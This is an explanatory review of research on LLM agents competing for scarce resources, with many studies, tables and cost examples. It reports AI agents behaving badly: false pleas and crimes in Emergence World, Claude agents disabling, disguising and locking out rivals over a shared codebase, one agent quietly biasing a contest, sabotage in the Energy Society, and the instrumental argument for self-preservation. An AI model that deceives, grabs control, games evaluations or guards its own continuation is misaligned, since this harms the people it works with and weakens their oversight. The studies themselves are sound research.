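In another test, nine jobs remained with one round left before the deadline, and the two servers could complete eight of them. Every agent saw a record of a successful job at A. GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 then sent all or nearly all their requests to A, leaving B idle or nearly idle, and completed about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured B, the smaller server, and completed only 4.9. If each agent had independently chosen A with probability 0.74, they would have completed 7.4 jobs on average.

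Each agent had interpreted the evidence correctly, and the waste came from all of them acting on it in the same way. This behaviour was not self-prioritising, because the agents gained nothing from it. An agent that joined eight others at A had a two-in-three chance of completing its job, but would have been certain to succeed at B. More reasoning didn't prevent the waste, since Sol and Opus both used a medium level of reasoning.

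Ezaki and colleagues then added a random number to each agent's instructions without explaining what it was for. In some groups all nine agents saw the same number, and in others each saw a different one. The table shows the average number of jobs completed, out of eight.

| Model | No number | Same number for all | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
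| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Different numbers helped Sol and Gemini because they gave the agents a basis for choosing differently from one another. With both models, the overall share of requests sent to A was almost the same whether the numbers matched or differed, so the gain came from how the choices were spread within each group. Haiku did not use the numbers on its own, but it spread its requests when given an explicit rule for using them.

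Crowding at A only mattered when capacity was short. With six jobs left instead of nine, or with a second round before the deadline, Haiku's agents still all chose A and lost nothing. When A's capacity was cut to three jobs, telling Luna's agents about the successful job reduced the number of jobs the group completed from 4.71 to 3.75, out of a possible five.

### Altruists that starve

Agents can also show too much restraint. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) simulates agents that share a lake and must eat a fixed amount each round. Some start with an altruistic norm, such as preserving the lake for future generations, and others with a selfish one, such as catching as much as possible while fish are abundant. Agents can punish each other, learn from others' results and vote on a group norm. A run ends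 when the fish run out or the first agent starves, so a group can fail with plenty of fish left.

The researchers compared a lake where fish grow back slowly with one where they grow back three times as fast. They first tested simple programs without language models. In the slow lake, altruistic groups lasted longest because they left enough fish to breed. In the fast lake, selfish groups outlasted altruistic groups, where some members caught too little to survive. Mixed groups did best there.

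Language models only partly followed this pattern. In the slow lake, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o lasted longer when they started as altruists, while smaller models used up the fish early whatever their starting norm. In the fast lake, smaller models often lasted longer when they started out selfish, and altruistic groups sometimes starved. DeepSeek often reached the 50-round limit, but GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 usually lasted only about 30 rounds because they kept to cautious norms.

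Larger models therefore coped better with scarcity here, whereas in Mori and Johnson's game they overloaded the system more often. But Gupta and colleagues ran each condition only ten times, and most differences between individual models in the slow lake were not statistically significant. In the fast lake, the choice of model accounted for 28 per cent of the variation in survival, while the share of altruists accounted for only 2 per cent.

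### Bidding for a share

Agents that compete for a fixed resource don't always waste much of it. In 1997 the mathematician Frank Kelly proposed a way to divide the capacity of a network. Each user pays what they bid and receives a share of the capacity in proportion to their bid. If the bids are 3 and 1, the first user gets three-quarters and the second gets one quarter.

If users treat the price per unit as fixed, this rule gives the capacity to those who value it most. But a large user's higher bid can raise the price of every unit, including units the user would have received anyway, so the user has a reason to bid less than the capacity is worth to it.

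Johari and Tsitsiklis proved that the total value to users in a Nash equilibrium is at least three-quarters of the best possible, according to *Welfare guarantees for proportional allocations* (2014). *On the Efficiency of the Proportional Allocation Mechanism for Divisible Resources* (2015) gives the same limit as a ratio of at most 4/3 between the best total and the equilibrium total. The proof assumes that each user's value rises with its share, and that each extra unit is worth no more to the user than the one before.

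The loss can get close to this limit. Suppose one user values the whole resource at 1, a very large number of small users each value it at 0.5, and smaller shares are worth proportionally less. The best division gives everything to the first user, for a total value of 1. In equilibrium, the first user bids for only half, because any more would raise the price by more than the extra share is worth to it. The others get the remaining half, and the total is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75.

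A strict limit on the resource doesn't increase the worst-case loss of value. *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game* studies users who share a resource that can expand at a cost, and finds that the loss can be as high as 34 per cent. For one family of cost functions, the worst loss approaches 25 per cent as the capacity becomes fixed. These percentages measure lost value relative to the best possible result, so the lower figure doesn't mean that users would be better off with less capacity.

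### Language models that lower their bids

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had agents based on Gemini Pro bid under Kelly's rule. When the agents were told to maximise their payoff in the current round only, their bids settled at the Nash equilibrium. In another version, they were told that if everyone lowered their bids by the same factor, they would keep the same shares and pay less. They were also advised to bid low as a signal, match low bids and punish anyone who took advantage. Pairs of agents then learned to keep their bids low.

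In this test, both agents valued the whole resource at 2. The table compares the equilibrium with a pair of low bids that one agent considered.

| Bid by each agent | Payoff for each agent | Paid to the operator | Total value of the resource to the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2 |

Yao and colleagues count only what the agents have left after paying, so they treat the lower bids as a move towards the social optimum. The three-quarters limit concerns the value users get from the resource, and that value is the same in both rows. The agents' gain of 0.8 comes entirely from the operator, much as a price agreement between sellers takes money from buyers. The experiment therefore shows that agents can cooperate with each other, but not that they used the resource better.

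A second game gives stronger evidence of useful restraint. Two agents each choose an amount *x* and earn *x*(15 − *X*), where *X* is their total. This is the same form as the earlier game, with 15 in place of 12. Both agents started at the equilibrium of 5, which earns each of them 25. By the fifth round both had cut back to 3.75, the best choice for the pair, which earns each of them about 28. Near the end, one agent went up to 4.5, and in the final round an agent chose 5.25, the most profitable response to 4.5.

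In larger groups, agents cooperated when they could see each other's choices but behaved erratically when they saw only the total. An agent can calculate its own payoff from the total but can't tell from it who is cooperating. Cooperation also broke down suddenly when one agent valued the resource much more than the other.

### When capability or scarcity does harm

These studies measure different things, including overloads, earnings, unfinished jobs and rounds survived, and none varies a model's capability while keeping everything else the same. The type of task may still explain some of the disagreement. Larger models did better in GovSim and in the slow lake, where agents had to think ahead and leave something for later. They had no clear advantage when agents needed to make different choices, as with the two servers. Better reasoning doesn't help much there if it leads agents with the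 same information to the same choice.

An abler model can also do more harm when a user asks for selfish behaviour, because it may carry out the request more effectively. Claude's strategies in the forest game suggest that the same ability can help a group when every user asks for cooperation.

Scarcity does the most harm when agents want more than is available and have no good way to limit or divide their requests. Setting a price, imposing a rule or giving each agent different information can reduce the damage, but each works only under certain conditions. When a resource is plentiful, agents that all make the same choice may do no harm, but agents that are too cautious can leave it unused or go without what they need.

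A better test of Johnson's claim would put smaller and larger versions of the same model into the same game and tell them all the capacity. It would reward an agent only for getting access, penalise it for failed requests, and count unused places as well as overloads.

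## When does an agent put its own survival or task first?

Agents in the lake simulations often starved because the group took too many fish or because some agents took too few. An agent might also put its own continued operation ahead of everyone else's needs, even if it isn't directly rewarded for surviving.

Suppose a delivery robot makes 20 deliveries a day and expects another 100 days in service. An action that adds one percentage point to its risk of a permanent breakdown reduces its expected lifetime total by 20 deliveries. A robot that maximises that total would therefore give up as many as 20 deliveries today to avoid the risk. But if the operator can replace the robot within a day, the same risk reduces the fleet's expected total by only 0.2 deliveries, with an added expected cost of 1 per cent of the price of a new robot. Similarly, a software agent that pays for its own computing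 time has a reason to hold on to money, because it earns nothing once the money runs out.

This reasoning holds only if the agent's reward stops when the agent does, it expects to earn more than it loses, it looks far enough ahead, and its actions affect whether it keeps running. For example, a robot that expected to lose more in fines for late parcels than it earned would do best to stop.

### The instrumental-goals argument

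An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues because it helps with its other goals. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers prevented it. A robot that delivers parcels and one that cleans windows have different goals, but both need electricity, and neither can do its job if someone dismantles it.

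In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Turner and colleagues proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most possible reward functions make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open, which often means avoiding shutdown. For example, suppose a robot can either switch off for good or go to one of three places and stay there. If we draw a reward for each of the four outcomes independently and at random from the same range, switching off is best only a quarter of the time. With nine places, it is best a tenth of the time.

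The main objection is that developers don't choose rewards at random, and training doesn't necessarily produce an agent that maximises its reward. We therefore can't work out how likely a real system is to resist shutdown by counting possible rewards. A language model may also have learned in training to accept shutdown. But even an ordinary reward can create the problem. A robot rewarded for each delivery has a reason to keep running if it plans far ahead. The argument therefore identifies an incentive, and experiments are needed to show whether agents act on it.

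### When an agent's losses stop at its budget

An agent that can run out of money may also take risks that its principal, the person or firm it works for, would refuse. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) modelled an agent that starts with a budget, adds its gains, subtracts its losses and stops for good when the budget reaches zero. If its budget is *b* and an action produces a reward *R*, the agent's own gain or loss is the larger of *R* and −*b*, so it can lose no more than *b*. The principal may have to pay the rest.

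Suppose that in the final round the agent can accept a gamble that gives +2 or −10 with equal chance, or decline and get nothing. If it accepts, the principal loses 4 on average. An agent with a budget of 1 can lose only 1, so its expected gain is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 and it accepts. An agent with a budget of 10 would bear the whole loss, so it declines. The agent accepts whenever its budget is below 2.

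Before the final round, the agent also has future earnings to lose. This can prevent a bad gamble but can also make the agent too cautious. The table compares the first gamble with one that gives +14 or −10, which is worth 2 to the principal. Each figure is the expected gain from accepting rather than declining. If the agent survives, it later earns 20 regardless of its budget.

| Gamble | Principal | Agent with budget 1, final round | Agent with budget 1, 20 still to earn | Agent with budget 100, 20 still to earn |
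|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 or −10 | −4 | +0.5 | −9.5 | −4 |
| +14 or −10 | +2 | +6.5 | −3.5 | +2 |

An agent that has a budget of 1 and still has 20 to earn declines both gambles, because each gives it a 50 per cent chance of losing those later earnings. The principal would want it to accept the second gamble if a replacement agent could earn the 20 instead. Without a replacement, the principal would lose the later earnings too, so declining would be right. With a budget of 100, the agent survives either result and makes the choice the principal wants.

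Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove versions of these results for a wider range of decisions. An agent with a large enough budget chooses whatever has the highest expected reward, and it needs less budget to do so as the end approaches. An agent with a small budget tends to take risks near the end and avoid them when the end is far off.

### A chatbot that might lose its user

One of their examples is a chatbot whose budget is the user's satisfaction. If satisfaction falls to zero, the user leaves. The table shows the value of three kinds of reply when satisfaction is 10 and one reply remains.

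| Reply | Possible effects on satisfaction | Expected effect | Expected effect with losses capped at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | always +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% +10, 10% −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | 95% +10, 5% −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best for the user on average, but the chatbot chooses the very detailed one because it ignores most of the possible loss of 100.

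In a very long conversation, the chatbot instead begins by asking for more detail, to build up satisfaction safely. Jarne Ornia and colleagues found that the switch came between 100 and 200 rounds. A rough calculation, which is not theirs, shows why the conversation has to be so long. If the chatbot asks questions, it needs 11 rounds to raise satisfaction from 10 to above 20, and it gives up about 6 points in each, or 66 in total. A very detailed answer raises satisfaction to 20 at once but has a 5 per cent chance of ending a conversation worth about 7 points a round. The expected loss from that risk is about 35 points with 100 rounds left and 70 with 200.

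Heavier penalties don't solve the problem. If the possible loss in the first gamble grew from 10 to 1,000, an agent with a budget of 1 could still lose only 1, so it would still accept in the final round. A reward of 1 for declining would work, because it exceeds the 0.5 the agent expects from accepting. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that the principal can always prevent an action by rewarding an alternative that shares no possible outcome with it. They can't guarantee a solution if every alternative shares an outcome with that action.

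### Five language models and two coins

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also tested five language models on a similar gamble. Each model had a budget of one dollar and chose between a silver coin, which always paid one dollar, and a gold coin, which won or lost ten dollars with equal chance. The researchers told each model to maximise its expected returns and said the game would stop if it ran out of money.

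In a three-round game, a player that never owes more than it has and makes the best choices after the first round can expect to finish with $6.88 if it starts with gold, or $6.50 if it starts with silver. A player that had to pay every loss in full would choose silver each time and gain three dollars. The three reasoning models (OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) all chose gold first when encouraged to think for as long as they needed, but silver when the prompt asked for a quick answer. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash chose silver either way. In a ten-round game, all five models started with silver.

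This fits the prediction that better planners exploit the limit on their losses, but Jarne Ornia and colleagues present it as an informal test, not a statistical result. A model can also reach the right choice through faulty reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro counted the full ten-dollar loss in the ten-round game, although it had capped the loss in the three-round game. The prompt also didn't mention an owner who would have to pay the rest of the loss. The test suggests that some models can work out when a risk is profitable for them, but it doesn't show that they would take it at someone else's expense.

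### Instructed to survive: the Energy Society

The coin game rewarded survival by letting only players with money continue. Experimenters can also tell agents to survive or give them a character that would protect itself. Self-preservation is unprompted only if it appears without such a reward, instruction or role.

In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026) explicitly told five small language models that staying active was their primary motivation, and deducted energy for every token they generated. A thousand tokens used 30 units of energy for a model with 4 billion parameters and 45 for one with 9 billion. An agent that ran out of energy stopped, and only a donation from another agent could restart it.

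Each simulated day, the agents could answer exam questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units of energy, donate energy or do nothing. Agents that correctly answered the same question split the reward. Each agent was prompted to maximise its own energy in one version of the experiment and the group's total in the other. Each version was run five times, for up to 30 days per run.

Agents pursuing their own energy never donated in the main experiment. When the goal was the group's total, Gemma4-E4B spent 29 per cent of its actions on donations and ran out of energy in two of the five runs, which never happened when it pursued its own energy. The agents sometimes gave away energy they needed to stay active, even with survival as their primary motivation.

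The donations didn't clearly help the group. Almost all of them went to the two largest models, which gained less than half a unit of energy for every unit they used, so reviving them tended to use up energy. Leaving them inactive might have been better for the group total, but it would have conflicted with the instruction to survive.

### When half the jobs disappear

Hansen and colleagues then cut the questions per day from 12 to 6, expecting the agents to struggle. The table shows the average number of days each agent was active.

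| Model | Own energy, 12 jobs | Own energy, 6 jobs | Group energy, 12 jobs | Group energy, 6 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 30.0 | 30.0 | 23.8 | 23.8 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.0 | 30.0 | 28.8 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 9.2 | 19.2 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.2 | 7.2 | 10.4 | 9.8 |

The three small models did no worse, while the results for the large ones were mixed. Nemotron and Qwen3.5-4B even became more efficient when pursuing the group's energy. They earned almost 1.3 units for each unit they spent with 6 jobs, up from about 0.9 with 12. They answered more of the hard questions correctly and used less energy deciding what to do, perhaps because they had fewer questions to compare.

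The cut to six jobs may not have created much scarcity, because five agents could still take one each and the two largest models soon dropped out. The best-paid questions did become scarcer, and agents chose the same question more often. A cut to two or three jobs would better test what agents do when there is not enough work for everyone.

Hansen and colleagues also let agents spend 10 units to sabotage a job so that nobody could earn from it. Only Qwen3-8B did this, four times, and only when pursuing its own energy. Sabotage also used up the agent's action for the day, so the agent gave up a chance to earn.

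Before acting, the agents could recommend jobs to each other. In the own-energy version, they more often steered several others towards the same job while avoiding it themselves, which would split the others' reward. They also sometimes asked for donations. This looks self-serving, but bad planning could produce the same recommendations. The experiment used five small models with five runs per setting, so the results can't show how larger models would behave.

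### Selfishness as a role

In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) simulated a group of prehistoric hunter-gatherers who could collect plants, hunt together, share food, rob each other and fight. Each run started with eight agents based on GPT-5-mini, all of which aimed to survive and reproduce. The prompts assigned two agents to each of four moral types. Selfish agents cared only about themselves, kin-focused agents also cared about relatives, reciprocal agents cared about those who cared about others in return, and universal agents cared about everyone. Children inherited their parents' type.

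When food was scarce, some selfish agents attacked other selfish agents. The attackers reasoned that these rivals were a deadly threat because they would never help them or share food. Kin-focused agents also attacked selfish agents before the selfish agents could do any harm. Zhou and colleagues describe killings between agents as rare, and they ran the scarce setting only four times. The table shows the number of runs in which each type still had living members at step 80.

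| Type | Abundant food, 8 runs | Scarce food, 4 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | 4 | 2 |
| Reciprocal | 2 | 3 |
| Kin-focused | 6 | 0 |
| Selfish | 2 | 1 |

Selfish agents lasted to the end in a quarter of the runs when food was scarce. The attacks may have contributed to their failures, but these agents survived just as rarely when food was plentiful. Kin-focused agents showed the largest change between the two settings, dropping from survival in six of eight runs to none of four.

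The simulation can't show that language models become selfish when food is short, because selfishness was part of the role some agents were given. The program also checked before each action that the agent's plan fitted its moral type. Zhou and colleagues accept that individual agents behave as instructed, and they focus on what happens to a population of them. The result at that level is more informative, because it suggests that an agent told only to look after itself may destroy its own group by treating other selfish agents as threats.

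### Crime and survival in Emergence World

In September 2026, Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* described Emergence World, a simulation made by the start-up Emergence AI. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) explains that ten agents live in a virtual town for 15 days. They can move around, trade credits, vote on laws and read real news. Agents die if they run out of energy or if the others vote to remove them. The rules forbid theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the software allows these acts.

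The researchers ran one world for each of four models and a fifth with all four. They also checked pleas for help against records of what each agent owned. In a typical false plea, an agent said that it had no credits and would shut down, although it still had credits. The table combines their figures with crime totals from Fortune (2026) and Gizmodo.

| World | Agents alive after 15 days | Crimes | Confirmed false pleas |
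|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | more than 183 | 3 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 | 7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | few | 0 |

The results don't support the idea that crime helped the agents survive. Everyone lived in both the Claude world, which had no crimes, and the Gemini world, which had many. Everyone died in the Grok and GPT-5-mini worlds, although only one of them was violent. In the mixed world, only 24 of the 237 crimes were thefts, which could give the thief something to live on. The rest were punches and arson, which don't directly provide energy or credits.

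False pleas are better evidence of self-prioritising behaviour, because an agent that makes one is trying to take credits from others when it isn't in immediate need. Claude agents made 0.12 confirmed false pleas per agent per day, and Grok agents made at least 0.1. Claude's total was 18 and Grok's was four, but all ten Claude agents lived for 15 days, while every Grok agent died within four days. The true rates may be higher, since the check could miss some deceptions. The records don't show how much anyone lost by responding to the pleas.

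An incentive to survive does not make every agent protect itself. The GPT-5-mini agents needed to stay alive to achieve anything else, but Gizmodo reports that they all died within a week because they failed to do what survival required. They may simply have planned badly. Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD* also mentions agents that chose to end their own existence.

Akkil and colleagues say their observations do not establish what caused the agents' behaviour. They report one representative run per world, although repeated runs had similar overall results, and they used cheaper models rather than each company's best. The company behind the simulation told Live Science that the agents turned to crime because they had enough time to develop distinct personalities. But the worlds had already diverged within the first week, and the Grok agents were all dead by the fourth day.

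Grok agents also broke the rules less often in the mixed world, in 0.4 per cent of their actions compared with 4.6 per cent when they lived only with each other. They may have copied calmer neighbours or had different opportunities. Repeating the simulation without the threat of running out of energy would help show how much of the crime and deception was related to survival.

### Three agents and one codebase

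An agent can harm others for the sake of its task even when its own survival isn't at stake. Anthropic tested this after seeing similar behaviour in real use. It instructed three copies of a Claude model to rewrite the same software, each in a different programming language. None initially knew about the others. Anthropic ran the test 120 times for each model and gave the agents four hours per run.

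The scarce resource was control of the codebase. There was only one live version of the software, so whichever agent controlled it prevented the other two from finishing. All three could have succeeded if each had worked on its own copy. As in Anthropic's pricing games and its job-queue test, each agent's instructions stated its own objective and left out the effect on the others.

Every model Anthropic tested soon assumed the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents shut down each other's programs, disguised their own and sometimes locked their rivals out. One agent recognised that a lockout might harm real colleagues, but weighed this against an endless conflict that would make the software unusable.

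The models differed greatly in how the conflict ended. Claude Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98 per cent of runs. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. In some other runs, all but one agent gave up. Agents that reached a truce often realised that the others were following conflicting instructions, removed their harmful programs, apologised and asked for a person to decide.

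Mythos models often locked out their rivals before making peace, and Anthropic warns that more capable agents can take forceful action faster. The 98 per cent figure measures only how conflicts ended, so it doesn't include the damage agents did before then.

This test comes closest to the instrumental-goals argument. The agents were told to complete a task, but nobody told them to seize control or keep their programs running. They did both, which helped them complete the task. They were protecting their work, and the test doesn't show that they valued their own survival.

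It also shows that such behaviour isn't inevitable. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest and keep whichever version of the software performed best. The agent working in Rust, a fast programming language, looked for measures that would favour Rust without seeming biased. But when it won, the other two accepted the result and abandoned their assigned tasks.

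## What brings an agent's reward back in line with the overall outcome?

The agents that fought over the codebase all worked for one operator, which could have rewarded each agent for the result of the whole project. An agent with this team reward can't gain by making the group worse off. Boats or software agents with different owners usually need a price, a limit or an agreement instead. Each remedy depends on somebody's knowledge of the group and can fail if that knowledge is wrong.

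### Team rewards and difference rewards

A team reward gives an agent the right goal but poor feedback. Suppose one robot in a fleet of 100 finds a shortcut that lets it make one more delivery a day. The fleet's total varies by dozens of deliveries from day to day because of traffic, orders and the other 99 robots, so the robot can hardly tell that the shortcut helped. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem.

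A difference reward removes much of this noise. It equals the group's result minus what the result would have been without the agent's action. In the depot with two chargers, the robot that stayed plugged in gained one delivery but made another robot miss three, so its difference reward for those extra minutes is −2. With four chargers, it is +1. The reward turns negative when chargers become scarce, and nobody has to rewrite it.

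Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, tested the idea at NASA on 168 simulated agents, who each chose one of seven nights a week to visit a bar. A night with *x* visitors was worth *x* × exp(−*x*/6) to the group, which peaks at about 2.2 with six visitors. Six visitors every night would take only 42 agents, but there were four times that many and none could stay at home. The agents learned only from their rewards in earlier weeks. The table shows a typical result after 2,000 weeks. The best possible weekly total was about 13.2.

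| What each agent received | Average value to the group |
|---|---|
| An equal share of its own night's value | 3.25 |
| The value of the whole week (team reward) | 6.01 |
| The difference it made to the week's value | 13.05 |

The equal shares always added up to the group's total value, yet they led to the worst result. An agent on a packed night earned almost nothing, but it could earn 0.31 by switching to a night with six visitors. The switch would lower the new night's value from 2.21 to 2.18, but the agent's share didn't reflect that loss. The agents kept moving until every night was overcrowded. With the difference reward, the same move would have earned −0.03, so the agents settled with six visitors on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh.

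Agents with the team reward also found the best arrangement eventually, but they took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long. In a version where only one night had any value, the team reward worked well for small groups but worked less well as the number of agents grew.

The difference reward also needed less information, because an agent could calculate it from the attendance on its own night, while the team reward required the attendance on all seven nights. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) describes the same problem with team rewards in large computer networks, where every router (a device that forwards data) would have to be sent the throughput of the entire network at each step.

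However, the bar had a known formula, so it was easy to work out what would have happened without a given agent. A depot operator would have to estimate how many deliveries the waiting robot would otherwise have made. The best arrangement also leaves 132 agents on a worthless night. That doesn't matter if they are programs with one owner, but people would want compensation or a turn on a better night.

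### From a difference reward to a toll

In the earlier game, three agents each earn *xᵢ*(12 − *X*), where *X* is their total use, and the group does best when *X* is 6. The team reward is the group's total earnings, *X*(12 − *X*). An agent's difference reward is the team reward minus what the other two would have earned without that agent, an amount that doesn't depend on the agent's own choice. Under either reward, an agent's gain per unit from using slightly more is 12 − 2*X*, which is zero when *X* is 6.

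An operator can also keep rewarding agents for their own earnings and charge them a toll of 4 per unit. The table shows what one agent receives under each system when the other two use 2 units each.

| Units it uses | Own earnings | Team reward | Difference reward | Own earnings after toll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 35 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 12 | 36 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 15 | 35 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 32 | 0 | 0 |

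The last two columns match because a difference reward here equals the agent's own earnings minus the loss it causes the others. When the others hold 4 units, each unit the agent adds lowers their combined earnings by 4, which is also what the toll charges for that unit.

The toll produces only one Nash equilibrium, in which each agent uses 2 units. Under the team and difference rewards, any division of 6 units among the agents is an equilibrium, including one in which a single agent uses all 6. But the right toll depends on the number of agents. With eleven agents it should be about 5.5. A lone agent should pay nothing, and a toll of 4 would make it use 4 units instead of 6, lowering the total value from 36 to 32.

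The toll also leaves the agents poorer unless they get the money back. Each keeps 4 after paying, compared with 9 when all three overused the resource. The operator collects 24, and returning 8 to each agent would raise their earnings to 12 each. The refund must not depend on the agent's own use. If each agent received a third of the tolls collected, it would get back a third of its own toll, and the toll would have to rise to 6 to have the same effect.

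### Who paid for New York's faster roads

On 5 January 2025, New York began charging vehicles to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street. Drivers normally consider their own delay when deciding whether to enter, but not the delay they cause everyone else. According to *ICYMI* (2026), a press release from the MTA, the transport authority that receives the money, 27 million fewer vehicles entered the zone in the scheme's first year, a fall of 11 per cent.

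*The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2025) uses Google Maps data to compare New York with other American cities, and estimates that the charge raised speeds in the zone by 11 per cent. The MTA reports a weekday rise of only 4 per cent, but it compares speeds with those of 2024 without adjusting for how traffic changed elsewhere. Roads outside the zone also became faster, especially those that drivers use to reach it.

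Draft slides for the study *The Short(ish)-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* break down the effects on people in private cars. The calculation values an hour at $40 and leaves out any benefit from spending the revenue. The times per trip are calculated from the totals in the slides.

| Car trips | Trips per day | Average time saved per trip | Gain or loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|
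| Charged | 274,000 | 2.8 minutes | −$1.7 million |
| Not charged | 27.3 million | 12 seconds | +$3.6 million |

Drivers who paid were the main losers. They paid $7.90 on average and would have had to value their time at $169 an hour to break even. Taxi passengers, who paid only about $1 extra, gained slightly. An earlier version of the study, *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (2025), estimated the overall gain to drivers at $14.3 million a week or more.

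The overall gain depends on counting 12 seconds saved by each of 300 drivers as equal to an hour saved by one. If such small savings don't benefit drivers, then drivers as a group were worse off until the city spent the revenue on something they valued. After costs, the charge raised over 550 million dollars in its first year, and this money goes to public transport. That helps bus and subway passengers, but it compensates only those drivers who also benefit from better public transport.

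The effects on businesses seem small. Cook and colleagues found little change in consumer spending or foot traffic. *Human mobility shapes how urban policy effects spread across cities* (2026) found no significant change in overall visits to Manhattan, although activity shifted unevenly between income groups.

A toll also needs an authority with the power to keep charging it. The Trump administration tried to end New York's congestion pricing, and a federal judge ruled its attempts illegal, according to Jalopnik's *Not Even Trump Can Stop NYC's Congestion Pricing, Judge Rules*. New Jersey and a truckers' association were still challenging the charge in court.

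### Quotas and catch shares

A quota limits how much each user may take. In the 12 − *X* game, a limit of 2 units each produces the same total as the toll. The operator must know the best total and measure each agent's use, but it doesn't need to know how much harm an extra unit does. A quota also holds the total steady if fish become more valuable, while boats facing a fixed toll would catch more. This makes quotas attractive for a stock that might collapse.

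An equal quota can give units to users who make poor use of them. In a fishery, a catch share gives each holder a percentage of the year's permitted catch, which the holder can often sell to someone who would use it better. A share also lets a boat wait for better weather or prices instead of racing to fill its hold before the fishery closes, as boats do when the government limits only the total catch.

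Suppose three fishing families each have a quota of 2 units of fish, and every unit earns 6. One family has an old boat that costs an extra 3 per unit to run, so it makes 6 in total instead of 12. If it sells its quota to another family for 4 per unit, it receives 8 without going to sea, and the buyer gains 4. The total catch stays the same and both families are better off.

The old boat's crew may be worse off, because they lose their work and get none of the money unless they own part of the share. Newcomers also have to buy shares that the first families may have received free. Shareholders now receive the surplus that Gordon saw being wasted under open access, so the initial division of shares matters a great deal to the people involved, though it may have little effect on fish stocks.

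### Rules that users enforce themselves

Users can also set their own limits and punish those who exceed them, as in the communities Ostrom studied. This doesn't require an outside authority that knows the right toll, but users must be able to see what others take.

The less often agents notice each other's breaches, the larger the penalty has to be. Suppose three agents agree to use 2 units each, and one that takes 4 units adds 4 to its reward that round. If the others notice every breach, a penalty just above 4 removes the gain. If they notice half the breaches, the penalty must exceed 8, and if they notice one in ten, it must exceed 40. A penalty that large would be a harsh response to an honest mistake. Graduated sanctions are gentler on mistakes because they start small, but they may not stop an agent that plans to cheat once and leave.

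Punishing others also takes time and can create enemies, so each user would prefer someone else to do it. In the lake simulation by Gupta and colleagues, punishing others lowered an agent's own payoff. When the users were simple programs, the fish ran out faster after the researchers switched punishment off in round 15.

Gupta and colleagues also tested which parts of their system helped groups of language models survive. With neither a shared rule nor the chance to learn from more successful agents, groups lasted 16.2 rounds on average. With learning alone, they lasted only 17.6, so copying the most successful agent may be a poor strategy when that agent got ahead by overfishing. Groups that voted on a rule but couldn't learn from each other's success lasted 27.1 rounds, or 38.2 if they started out selfish. With only the voted rule, GPT-4o's groups lasted about 17 rounds, compared with 32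 for the other models.

### Contracts and mediators for language models

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to help LLM agents cooperate. It tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, each told to maximise its own points. The models played four games in which everyone gains if all cooperate, but each player has a reason not to.

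In one of these games, the prisoner's dilemma, two players receive 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the other does.

A contract can change this by making anyone who defects give the other player 2 points. Cooperating then earns more whatever the other player does. Against a cooperator, defecting earns 1 instead of 3, while cooperating earns 2. Against a defector, defecting still earns 1 because the two transfers cancel out, while cooperating earns 2 instead of 0.

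A mediator chooses on behalf of players who hand over their decision. It could be set to cooperate if both players use it and to defect if only one does. A player then risks nothing by using the mediator, and both get 2 points if they both use it. Tewolde and colleagues let the models propose contracts and mediators and vote on which to adopt.

They also tested repeated games with the same partner, and reputation systems in which partners changed but players could see each other's past behaviour. In the table, 0 is the result if everyone defects and 1 is the result if everyone cooperates. The last column shows what happened when simulated users gradually moved to the models that earned more.

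| Mechanism | Average score | Score after users switched models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including partners' past partners | 0.23 | not measured |
| Reputation, partner's own history only | 0.32 | not measured |
| Repeated games with one partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

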